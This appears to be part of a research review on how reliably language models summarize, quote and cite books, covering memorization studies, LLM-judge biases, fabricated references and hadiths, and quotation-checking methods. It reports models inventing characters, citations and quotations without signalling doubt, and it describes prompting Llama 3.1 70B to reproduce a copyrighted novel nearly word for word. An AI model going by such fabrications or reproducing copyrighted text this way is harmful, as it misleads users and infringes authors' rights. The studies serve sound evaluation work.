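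| *Hamlet* | 19 to 25 with Gemini as the writer, far lower with GPT-4.1 | Drama may be harder to summarize from the text |
| *The Count of Monte Cristo* | Above 20 for some pairs of writer and judge | Models neglect the middle of a very long text |

The result for *The Divine Comedy* has little to do with memory. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries of these four books and found that Gemini had left some of its summaries of the poem unfinished, although it had room to write more. It tended to summarize chapter by chapter, and the poem has a hundred cantos. GPT-4.1 did no worse with the poem in its prompt than it did from memory.

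*Hamlet* is harder to explain because it is too short for length to be the reason. Ibsen's *A Doll's House* and Pirandello's *Six Characters in Search of an Author* are also plays, but Fu and colleagues don't discuss either as an exception. Only one of the two models, Gemini, does badly on *Hamlet*, so a quirk of that model is as likely an explanation as a general difficulty with drama.

The explanation for *The Count of Monte Cristo* has more support. When Hicke and colleagues gave models the full text of a novel, the summaries leaned toward the end of the book more than Wikipedia's summaries or the models' own summaries from memory did. They also measured which chapter received the most attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, as the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 wrote each sentence. For the short *Carmilla*, the sentence described that chapter 86% of the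 time with one prompt and 95% with another. For *Rookwood*, which has 51 chapters, it did so 25% and 33% of the time. These attention results cover only one small model and four books, and they cannot explain why *Don Quixote* and *Anna Karenina*, which are also very long, were not exceptions too.

Having the text does not prevent errors either. In *Carmilla*, a vampire who uses the name Millarca kills General Spielsdorf's niece, Bertha. Two small models, GLM 4 and the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, had the whole story in their prompts but still wrote that the niece was Millarca.

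The study also, in effect, compared memory alone with memory and text together, rather than remembering with reading. In the prompt with the text, Fu and colleagues left out the title and author and told the models not to use prior knowledge of the book. But a model can recognize *Pride and Prejudice* from its first sentence, and no instruction can remove what it has learned. For a book like Johnson's, a summary from memory would have far less to draw on, so supplying the text should help much more.

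### What a judge without the book can miss

Unlike Coronado-Blázquez's judges, Fu and colleagues' judges had no reference summary in their prompt, so a summary could win a comparison because it included an invented character. When Hicke and colleagues gave the 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 only the title and author of *Carmilla*, its summary included Theodor, a young officer who falls in love with Carmilla, survives an attack and helps to kill her. Le Fanu's story has no such officer. A judge comparing that summary with an accurate one would see that the accurate one lacks Theodor and might prefer the summary that includes him.

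Such inventions should be more common in summaries from memory, so this flaw probably made those summaries look better than they were. If so, having the text helped more than the totals show.

Length may have had the opposite effect. In Hicke and colleagues' tests, summaries from the text averaged 763 tokens, and summaries from the title and author averaged 477. Longer summaries usually contain more of the story, but some judges also favor length for its own sake. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with answers padded with filler. Gemini and Llama models tended to pick the padded answer, Claude tended to pick the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. That could be one reason Gemini, as a judge in Fu and colleagues' study, favored the summaries from the text more than GPT-4.1 did.

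The printed prompt also puts the summary from memory first. If a judge preferred the first or the second position, that preference would have shifted every comparison in the same direction. Swapping the order in half of the pairs would have revealed it. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries themselves and generally agreed with the judges, but they checked only the four exceptions.

A judge that overlooks false statements does the most harm here. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists insensitivity to factual errors as a known bias, along with a preference for rich description even where the extra detail is unnecessary. A confabulated chapter summary is full of such description, and a judge can recognize its errors only if it has something to compare the summary with.

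Model judges do much better when they have the right answer. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade short answers to questions about novels against known correct answers. On a hundred of them, its agreement with the researchers' verdicts was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Hicke and colleagues gave a model one chapter at a time and asked which sentences of a summary described that chapter. On a test set that two people had matched by hand, the best model scored 88 out of 100, and the cheaper one used for the study scored 80. This method is slower than asking for a single grade and still imperfect, but the judge can consult the book. Human readers who know the book and check a summary claim by claim would be better still, but much more expensive.

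### Newer models and untested books

The models in both studies are now old, and four of Coronado-Blázquez's six were small even in 2025. Among newer tests, Hicke and colleagues' covers the widest range of models, and the large models did far better than the small ones. Across summaries written with the text and from memory, 27% of the sentences by the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 matched no chapter, compared with 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6% for GPT 5.4. Half of the summaries were from memory, so even if all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unmatched sentences came from that half, about one in ten of its sentences from memory would match no chapter, close to the share in Wikipedia's summaries.

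Some of the 150 novels, such as *Rookwood* and *Gryll Grange*, have few readers today. But Hicke and colleagues chose only novels that are out of copyright and have a plot summary on Wikipedia, so a model had at least two good sources to learn from, which is unusual for obscure books. A recent book with few readers may have neither source.

Du and colleagues included some books still in copyright, and their work gives an idea of how many plot questions large models can answer from memory. They had a model draft 11,584 questions about 103 novels, using the novels and online encyclopedia articles. They then dropped every question that GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the book, which removed most of them. The best score without the book on the 1,124 questions that passed all the filters was 11.7%, which is low because the researchers had already removed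 the questions that models could answer. The questions started from the encyclopedia articles, so they favor the parts of a plot that a model is most likely to have read about.

We know of no comparable test of nonfiction or of single chapters, although one may exist. Nonfiction could be harder in one respect, because a wrong account of an argument can sound as reasonable as the right one. Illingworth's paper on poetry workshops, with its invented memory experiment, is an example. Coronado-Blázquez proposes testing summaries that stop halfway through a book, or at 70%, to avoid spoilers. To do that well, a model would need to know where events fall in the book, as it would when a user asks for a summary of chapter 7.

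These summary tests also gave the models no good way to express doubt. Coronado-Blázquez asked for every main event and the conclusion, as did Fu and colleagues. A model that stopped where its knowledge ended would have lost points for the missing events, while one that made them up might have kept some. Hicke and colleagues' prompt told the models to respond with only the summary. GLM 4 knew little more than the premise of *Carmilla* but could not have said so without disobeying the prompt.

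## How much of the text of books models have memorized

Testing whether a model has memorized the wording of *Pride and Prejudice* is simpler than grading its summary of the novel. Each passage has only one correct continuation, whereas grading a summary takes judgment because two accurate summaries may not share a single sentence. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models this way on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used as training data.

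### How the test works

Cooper and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they needed to see the probability that a model gives to each possible next token. They took a passage of 100 tokens from a book, gave the model the first 50, and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the other 50. If t₁ to t₁₀₀ are the tokens of the passage, then

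p = P(t₅₁ | t₁ … t₅₀) × P(t₅₂ | t₁ … t₅₁) × … × P(t₁₀₀ | t₁ … t₉₉)

Each factor is the probability of the correct next token, given everything before it. Suppose that after "It is a truth" a model gives "universally" a probability of 0.98, then "acknowledged" 0.99, and then the comma 0.95. The probability of all three is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.92. In a sentence that was not in its training data, the three probabilities might be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.006.

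If every correct token in a 50-token continuation has a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the chance is less than one in a quadrillion. Cooper and colleagues counted a continuation as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%, so that the model would produce it word for word at least once in a thousand tries on average. To reach that cutoff, the 50 tokens need an average probability (geometric mean) of about 87%.

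The researchers then repeated the calculation every ten characters to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 271,000 characters, gives some 27,000 overlapping passages. A book's coverage is the share of its text that falls within at least one memorized continuation. If a model has 50% coverage of a book, half of the text lies in short pieces that the model could complete if given the 50 tokens before each one, but the model could not necessarily write out half of the book on request.

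A good model might guess 50 tokens of ordinary prose without having memorized them, so Cooper and colleagues also ran the test on books that the models could not have memorized. One was *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a 2025 novel that came out after Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B. The model could reproduce the book's copyright notice and some popular quotations, but its chance of reproducing any other passage was less than one in a quadrillion. The 0.1% cutoff is therefore strict, and the test is more likely to miss memorized text than to count lucky guesses. It also misses near-copies. Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that a model can memorize a version of a passage that has a semicolon where the book has a comma.

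### From *Harry Potter* to *Sandman Slim*

Llama 3.1 70B generally memorized more than the other models. Its coverage of most of the 200 books was still below 2%, but its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. The model wrote out nearly all of the 304-page book when given only the start of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and the next chapter heading whenever it stopped at the end of a chapter. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes near-verbatim copies of the same Harry Potter book and of George Orwell's *1984* extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model.

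An average would hide such cases, since Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the passages that the researchers drew at random from Books3. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter* and of Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim* lies in continuations with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
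|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Developers trained all three models on Books3, which contains both novels. Pythia, the smallest of the three, memorized almost nothing of either. The two Llama models are about the same size and come from the same company, but the newer one memorized far more of *Harry Potter*. Models from different companies can differ just as widely. Llama 3.1 70B had 49% coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for a DeepSeek model and 6% for a Qwen model of similar size. So we can't infer that a model can quote a book just because the book was in its training data, and one model's result is weak evidence about another's.

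Memorization is also uneven within a book. Llama 3.1 70B had 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. The seven largest models all memorized text in the same two parts of the novel, which contain famous lines that many websites quote. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete four short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were famous quotations within the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Zhang and colleagues inferred from OLMo's training that online excerpts can leave a partial memory of a book even if its full text was never in the data, and Phi 4's completions are stronger evidence for this.

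How much memorized text a model reproduces also depends on the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B 800 tokens of *Beloved* at a time instead of 50, its coverage of the novel rose from 12.5% to nearly 80%. The model had memorized much of the novel but needed a page or two of it as a cue. A user who asks for a summary usually gives only the title and the author.

Chat training also affects how much of a book a model recites. In *Memorization*, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had no chat training, reproduced passages of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* almost perfectly. The chat version scored low on all nine books tested, including *Alice*. Developers train assistants not to recite long passages, so an assistant's failure to recite a page is poor evidence that it doesn't know the book.

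Cooper and colleagues picked only half of their 200 books at random. They chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones, and books by authors who were suing Meta, so the sample does not represent books in general. The models they tested all date from 2023 and 2024. Newer Llama models typically memorized more than older ones of similar size, but that trend does not show how much a current model has memorized.

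### Popularity as a predictor

A book's popularity gives some indication of how much of it a model has memorized, and looking it up is easier than running 27,000 calculations for a novel. *Memorization* tested a version of Llama 3.1 70B on 32 public-domain books, giving it 500 tokens of a book at a time and comparing its next 30 tokens with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1 for shared words. *The Communist Manifesto* scored 0.95, *Alice* 0.91 and *Romeo and Juliet* 0.76. Across the 32 books, the scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the number of Goodreads ratings.

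A correlation of 0.5 leaves about three quarters of the variation unexplained. Part of the correlation may also come from five books that Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books, added after the model's knowledge cutoff. Four of the five had hardly any ratings, and the model had probably never seen them, so they would score low whatever the effect of popularity. There were also exceptions among the older books. *The First Book of Adam and Eve* had only 344 ratings, but the base model scored above 0.4 on it, as it did on *Peter Pan* and *The Time Machine*, which had hundreds of thousands. This may be because many religious websites carry the text.

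Models may recall popular books more easily because their training data contain more copies of them. *Hubble* (2025) describes models trained on passages from popular and unpopular books, with each passage inserted a controlled number of times. A model with 1 billion parameters memorized both groups about equally well, and one with 8 billion memorized the popular books only slightly better. These are small models, but the result suggests that repetition of the text matters more than fame. A model could therefore memorize very little of the wording of a novel that thousands of people discuss without quoting.

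The books that appear most often online are also a narrow selection. Chang and colleagues tested whether models could fill in missing names from books, and Zhang and colleagues reprint GPT-4's scores. GPT-4 got about 24% right for literature from before 1923 and for science fiction and fantasy, about 2% for English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, and less than 2% for fiction by Black authors. A user in Lagos who asks about a novel that is popular there may therefore get a worse answer than its popularity would suggest.

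For academic works, citation counts can stand in for popularity. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 suggest 100 computer science papers from memory and checked each reference by hand. Among the papers that existed, the accuracy of the references rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Each tenfold increase in citations raised the accuracy score by about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Niimi estimates that the model starts to shift from inventing references to recalling them at around 90 citations, and finds nearly perfect references from 1,248 citations upward.

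That higher figure doesn't guarantee accuracy, however. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong journal and year for a paper with more than 12,000 citations. It also confused well-known papers with one another. One reference had authors from a famous Ian Goodfellow paper but a title that partly resembled those of survey articles on the same subject. The model could presumably confuse volumes of a popular series in the same way, even if it is accurate about the series as a whole.

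The parts of a reference also became reliable at different citation counts. Titles and first authors grew steadily more accurate as citations rose, even among less cited papers. Full author lists and journal names were rarely right below about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers were unreliable even above that. This fits the scale from premise to page number, since people mention a paper's title and first author far more often than its pages.

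The year had almost no relation to citations. Niimi suggests that the model guessed a year in which the topic was popular, but it may have copied the year from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and gave 2023 as an example year. Niimi compares four of the faulty references with the real ones, and in all four the model wrongly gave 2023.

### Plot without wording

A model that can reproduce little of a book's text may still know facts about the book. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested models on both wording and facts from the same 16 copyrighted novels in *CopyBench*. For wording, they gave a model 200 words of a novel and checked whether the next 50 words it wrote closely matched the original. For facts, they asked short questions about the novels' contents and scored the answers from 0 to 100.

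| Model | Close matches in wording | Score on questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 18.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 40.0 |

The smaller model could reproduce almost none of the wording but still got some answers right.

Chen and colleagues also gave models the opening of a scene based on a real novel and asked them to continue it as an original story. They used 118 novels with study guides, and counted how often a story took more than three additional characters, or more than five major events, from the novel. Llama 3 8B exceeded the character cutoff in 4.5% of its stories and the event cutoff in 2.3%, while Llama 3 70B did so in 15.6% and 6.9%. These rates can't be compared with the rates for copied wording, because the books and cutoffs differ, but they show that a model can reproduce a novel's characters and events in its own words.

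In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and describe each one in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents. They trained models on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then asked questions about the events. The models learned facts better from the varied documents than from compact lists of the same facts. When the invented documents made up half or more of the training text, the models memorized the wording but showed no sign of learning anything that helped with other documents about the same events.

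Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of the improvement in answering questions may come from learning what the invented documents were generally like rather than particular facts. But if the same is true of books, a model learns a plot best from many different retellings and exact wording best from many identical copies. A recent bestseller may have hundreds of reviews and several plot summaries online but no free copy of its text. A model could summarize such a book well and still invent every quotation, so a correct summary doesn't show that its quotations are real.

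### Finding chapter 7

Even a model that has memorized a whole book may be unable to find a particular part of it. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to memorize hundreds of Wikipedia passages. Given a passage's title, it could recite the whole passage word for word 85% of the time. When asked for one sentence by its number, it was right only 34.5% of the time, mostly on first sentences. This rose to 97% when the passage was in its prompt.

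The model did remember the other sentences. When it first recited the whole passage from memory and then picked out the sentence, its accuracy rose to 98.5%. GPT-2 is old, and newer models may do better, but Llama 3.1 70B also reproduced *Harry Potter* from the beginning, generating each piece from the text before it. To reach chapter 7 this way, an assistant would have to write out the first six chapters. The heading "Chapter 7" is a weak cue by itself because it appears in thousands of books.

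A study guide may help more with such a request than the novel, because it puts the title, chapter number and events close together. If a book has no guide, a model might know the events but not which chapters they happen in.

In *Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2024) tested models' memory for order by showing them two short extracts from a book and asking which came first. Two small models, one from Meta and one from Mistral, did little better than chance even after the researchers had trained them on the books' full text. When the prompt included a 250-word excerpt containing both extracts, a model could get up to 95% right.

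The same test was given to 155 people who had read Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, on average about a week after they finished it. They were right 64% of the time with 50-word extracts, and 76% of the time when the extracts were more than 25,000 words apart. So the readers remembered the rough order of events, which the two models had not learned from training on the text. Pink and colleagues did not show that the models had memorized the books, and larger models may learn order better. A model with the same weakness could describe real events from Johnson's *To Be a Friend Is Fatal* but put them in the wrong chapter.

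## How often quotations and references come out wrong

A user who asks an assistant for a quotation usually wants something an author said about a subject, so the model has to produce the words without the 50-token cue that Cooper and colleagues gave. Scripture is well suited to measuring how often the words are wrong, because its wording is fixed and anyone can look up a verse.

### Verses and sayings

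The Quran is a fairly short book with a standard text. The Hadiths, reports of what Muhammad said and did, fill several much larger collections, and their wording varies more. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) put 251 questions in Arabic to six models and asked for evidence from both sources. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every passage a model presented as a verse or a Hadith and checked its wording against the Quran or six authoritative Hadith collections.

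| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84% | 654 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82% | 467 | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 548 | 65% | 372 | 38% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 42% | 83 | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 7% | 55 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 5% | 564 | 0.5% |

ALLaM, a model built for Arabic and English, is about the same size as Llama but far more accurate. Llama produced more than two Hadiths per question, but only three of the 564 were correct. The number of quotations in an answer is therefore no guide to whether the model can reproduce the source accurately. All six models are small, so these rates don't carry over to the leading assistants.

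Retrieval, which fetches passages and puts them in the prompt, helped Gemma a good deal, but 18% of its verses and 37% of its Hadiths were still wrong. Some of these may have been accurate excerpts, because the experts counted an incomplete verse as an error. They also counted a wrong diacritic (a mark that shows how to pronounce a word), since it can change the meaning. But they didn't check verse numbers or sources, so a genuine verse with the wrong chapter number passed.

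A competition then used these answers for three tasks. The first was to find the quotations in an answer, and the best system reached an F1 score of 90 out of 100. The second was to judge whether each quotation was correct. Even with the full text of the sources, the best system was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 70% for calling every quotation correct.

The third task was to supply the correct text for each false quotation, or to report that none existed. The best system scored 68.2%, but a program that always reported "none" would have scored 67.5%, because the experts could not match about two thirds of the false quotations in the test to any real verse or Hadith. Most of the errors were inventions, so correcting their wording would not have fixed them.

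A quotation can also have the right words and the wrong source, like Broussard's in Rosenbaum's book. The 2026 competition described in IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* therefore requires systems to separately judge a Hadith's wording, its chain of narrators and the collection it supposedly comes from. A related competition, *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), includes questions on Islamic knowledge because an answer can be mostly right but have the wrong verse number or attribution.

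### One or two changed words

Most of the inventions in Mubarak and colleagues' data were very different from any real text. A single wrong word in a quotation is harder to notice. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI systems could catch such errors in legal briefs. They define a verbatim misquote as a quotation whose exact words do not appear in the cited case. To make test cases, they took excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in US appeals courts before 2022 and had a language model replace one or two words in a quotation with synonyms. In one example, a dispute that "specifically falls within those carve-outs" became one that "specifically resides within those exclusions".

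The altered sentence means the same as the original, so a checker has to compare the words, as with the McIntyre quotation in Rosenbaum's book. The systems could search the web and look up cases in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. Besides misquotes, the planted errors in the excerpts included invented cases and wrong page numbers.

| System | Misquotes caught | Wrong page numbers caught | Alarms that were right, all errors |
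|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 53% | 41% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 72% | 4% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 19% | 12% |

The figures for misquotes have margins of error of 6 to 14 points. GPT-5 missed very few misquotes, but about three in five of its alarms were false, and a person would have to check every alarm. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

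An ordinary text search would catch almost every one of these misquotes, because swapping a word for a synonym always breaks an exact match, but finding the right court opinion to search is hard. Qwen3-8B used nearly half of its actions to look up citations and only 15% to search inside opinions, compared with 37% for GPT-5. Looking up a citation can confirm that a case exists, but not that the quotation is accurate. Page numbers were difficult for a different reason: for many cases, only paid databases have them.

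The checkers also found slips people made before chatbots existed. One brief misquoted a court's phrase "jurisdiction of all" as "jurisdiction over all". A single wrong word in a quotation is therefore weak evidence that someone used AI.

Liu and colleagues planted the errors in their benchmark, so it can't measure how often models make them. In a separate experiment, they gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The GPT-4o models cited the least famous cases of all, so a shift to more obscure cases doesn't explain the rise. These rates leave out misquotes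 and real cases that do not support the point they are cited for, so the share of citations with some error must be higher.

### References on request and in print

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates. They asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science and searched for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Of the 331,809 references they could extract from the answers, 50.29% were invalid. The rate was 14% for DeepSeek's model, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4, 51% for GPT-5 and 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

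The prompt helps explain why the rates are so high. The model had to give exactly 10, 20 or 30 references "based on your knowledge" of the field, with no explanations or apologies. The prompt therefore required references from memory and, like the prompts in the summary tests, did not allow the model to decline.

Xu and colleagues also turned on online search together with step-by-step reasoning in some runs. The average rate was 55% with these settings and 53% without them. This comparison may not show whether search helps, because the researchers set the options through an outside service and warn that the switches may not have activated the developers' own search tools. A model that looked up each title should have done much better than 55%, so nearly all of the references most likely came from memory.

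Xu and colleagues found no consistent difference in accuracy between requests for ten references and requests for thirty. The models were apparently mixing real and invented papers from the start, rather than inventing papers only after they ran out of ones they knew. Accuracy varied much more by publication year. Among references dated 2000, 28% were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025, near the end of the period covered by the models' training data.

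These figures measure only whether the title is real, so a reference with the wrong authors or journal still counted as valid. Niimi's test showed that such details are often wrong even when the title is right.

Published papers have far fewer false references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references match no database entry because they contain a typing error or cite an obscure source. To allow for these, the researchers took the share of unmatched references from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase since then as invented.

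| Collection | References probably invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% |
| PubMed Central (peer-reviewed medicine and biology) | 0.27% |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% |
| SSRN (social science, law and humanities preprints) | 1.91% |

The rate in Xu and colleagues' experiment is more than a hundred times the rate on arXiv, but both can be right. Every reference in the experiment came from a model, whereas researchers find many of their references themselves. Researchers also remove some of the false references a model suggests, which is why Zhao and colleagues regard experiments like Xu's as an upper bound.

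For the same reasons, the 0.39% figure doesn't measure how often an AI assistant gets references wrong. Nobody knows what share of the references a model suggested. If it were one in twenty, 0.39% of all references would be about 8% of the suggested ones. A user who copies an assistant's sources without checking them faces the higher rate.

Later checks remove few of the false references that get into a manuscript. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and were later published in medical and biological journals. They estimated that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

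### False quotations from supplied documents

A model can misquote a document it has been given, as probably happened when AI "fixed" quotations in Rosenbaum's manuscript. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested this with the kind of work reporters do. They collected 300 articles, court documents and papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They gave 10, 100 or all 300 at a time to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that links its claims to passages in the user's documents, and asked five questions about them, from very broad to very specific.

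Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one false or unsupported statement. The share was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Several of the errors were fabricated quotations, even though the models had the documents. Hagar and colleagues do not give a separate rate for fabricated quotations or say which tools produced them.

The sample is also very small. ChatGPT gave ten answers, because it accepted no more than 100 documents, and the other two gave 15 each. NotebookLM's 13% is two answers out of 15, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 40%. All the answers were on one topic, and one person judged them in the summer of 2025. NotebookLM may have done better because it has to point to a passage for each claim, but the tools differ in so many ways that the test can't confirm this.

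More often, the models overinterpreted the documents. They made unsupported claims about a document's intended audience, or reported a senator's opinion as fact. The second error is a kind of misattribution that a quotation checker cannot detect, because the model has dropped both the quotation marks and the senator's name.

### How to check a quotation

A program can check most quotations in a few steps if it has the source. For example, suppose the program has the whole text of *Pride and Prejudice* and an assistant quotes Mr. Darcy's remark about Elizabeth, "She is tolerable, but not handsome enough to tempt me."

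The program first normalizes both texts to remove differences that don't matter. It changes capitals to lowercase, drops punctuation and rejoins words split by line breaks. Editions of the novel differ in the punctuation after "tolerable", so without this step a correct quotation could fail because of a semicolon. But normalizing can also hide errors. A program that dropped the diacritics from a verse of the Quran would miss errors that Mubarak and colleagues' experts counted.

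The program then searches the book for an exact match. If the assistant wrote "not pretty enough to tempt me", the search finds nothing, so the wording is wrong. This step catches Liu and colleagues' synonyms. But an exact match can still mislead. An assistant that quoted only "handsome enough to tempt me" would match the novel's words but reverse Darcy's meaning. The rule against incomplete verses guards against this, though it is too strict for novels, where people often quote parts of sentences. For a short quotation, the program should at least show the whole sentence.

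If there is no exact match, the program looks for the closest passage. A common measure counts the edits, meaning single letters or spaces to add, delete or change, that turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer text)

After normalization, Darcy's line has 52 characters, including spaces.

| Version that the assistant gives | Edits | Similarity | Meaning |
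|---|---|---|---|
| She is tolerable, but not handsome enough to tempt me | 0 | 1.00 | Correct |
| She is tolerable, but handsome enough to tempt me | 4 | 0.92 | Reversed |
| She is tolerable, but not pretty enough to tempt me | 8 | 0.85 | Nearly the same |

Xu and colleagues used this kind of measure for titles and accepted anything above 0.9. This cutoff worked well, since only 0.4% of the references in real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those from the models. The same cutoff would be a mistake for quotations because it would accept the version without "not" and reject the milder error. Near matching helps find the line that the assistant was probably trying to quote, so that a person can compare the two versions. Any difference between them still has to count as an error, however high the score.

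A loose paraphrase, such as "Her looks are passable, but they don't interest me", shares too few letters with the original for this to work. One team in the 2025 competition therefore added a final step that searched by meaning. This might find Darcy's line and show that the assistant had put quotation marks around a paraphrase. If the search finds nothing close, the quotation probably has no source in this book.

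Finally, the program has to check the speaker, the work and the location. Darcy says the line to his friend Bingley at a ball in chapter 3. An assistant could quote the words exactly but attribute them to Bingley, present them as Austen's own opinion, or place them in *Emma* or in chapter 7. The earlier steps would catch only the wrong book, because a search of *Emma* would find nothing. The program needs the surrounding text to identify the speaker, because the name is often outside the quotation marks or several lines away. It can check a page number only against the same edition.

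Checking a quotation or reference depends on having the right source, because a web search may find an error that people have copied from one another. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cite "AugMix", an article on image recognition, under the same wrong title, which probably came from a website's "cite" button. A popular misquotation of Austen could pass a check in the same way if the program searched quotation sites instead of the novel.

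Failing to find a source does not prove that a citation is false. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked 66% of them as false, and GPT-5 marked 25%. The same could easily happen with a copyrighted book like Johnson's, because a checker may be unable to search its full text.

A checker therefore needs a third option, besides "correct" and "false", for quotations it cannot settle. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin include one in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*. Their system for checking verses and Hadiths compares the judgments from seven model runs on each quotation and withholds a verdict when they differ too much.

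## Whether a model can tell which books it knows

An assistant that summarizes a book from memory cannot check its claims against the text, so any warning that it is about to invent something has to come from the model. The warning could concern whether the book is familiar, whether a particular claim is reliable, or where that claim came from. Good performance on one of these does not guarantee good performance on the others. A person can know *Pride and Prejudice* well, misremember who visits Netherfield, and have no idea whether the mistake came from the novel or the television serial.

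### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines or answers

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied familiarity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They looked for features, patterns of activity inside a model that tend to go with one concept, such as Texas or basketball. To find these features, they trained a more readable stand-in for part of the model, then traced how its features strengthen or weaken one another. They tested their conclusions by turning features up or down in the real model.

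One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name that means nothing to the model. When Haiku simply continued the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a model fresh from pretraining would, it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the question in a chat, it apologized and wrote that it could find no record of such a sports figure. The researchers explain the second response, and the correct answer about the basketball player Michael Jordan, as follows:

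1. The format of a chat between a user and an assistant activates "can't answer" features. They are on by default, whatever the question.
2. An unfamiliar name leaves a group of "unknown name" features active, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features. The model declines.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress both of the other groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

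If this is right, changing the features should change the answer.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Turn up "known answer" | The model names a sport, seemingly at random, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Turn down "known answer" | The model sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Turn up "unknown name" | The model still does not decline |

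The last result surprised the researchers because by their account the model should have refused. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### A famous name and the wrong paper

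When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That paper is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The guess was sensible, since Karpathy works on the same kind of network and co-wrote another well-known paper with "ImageNet" in its title, but the model did not present it as a guess. When asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

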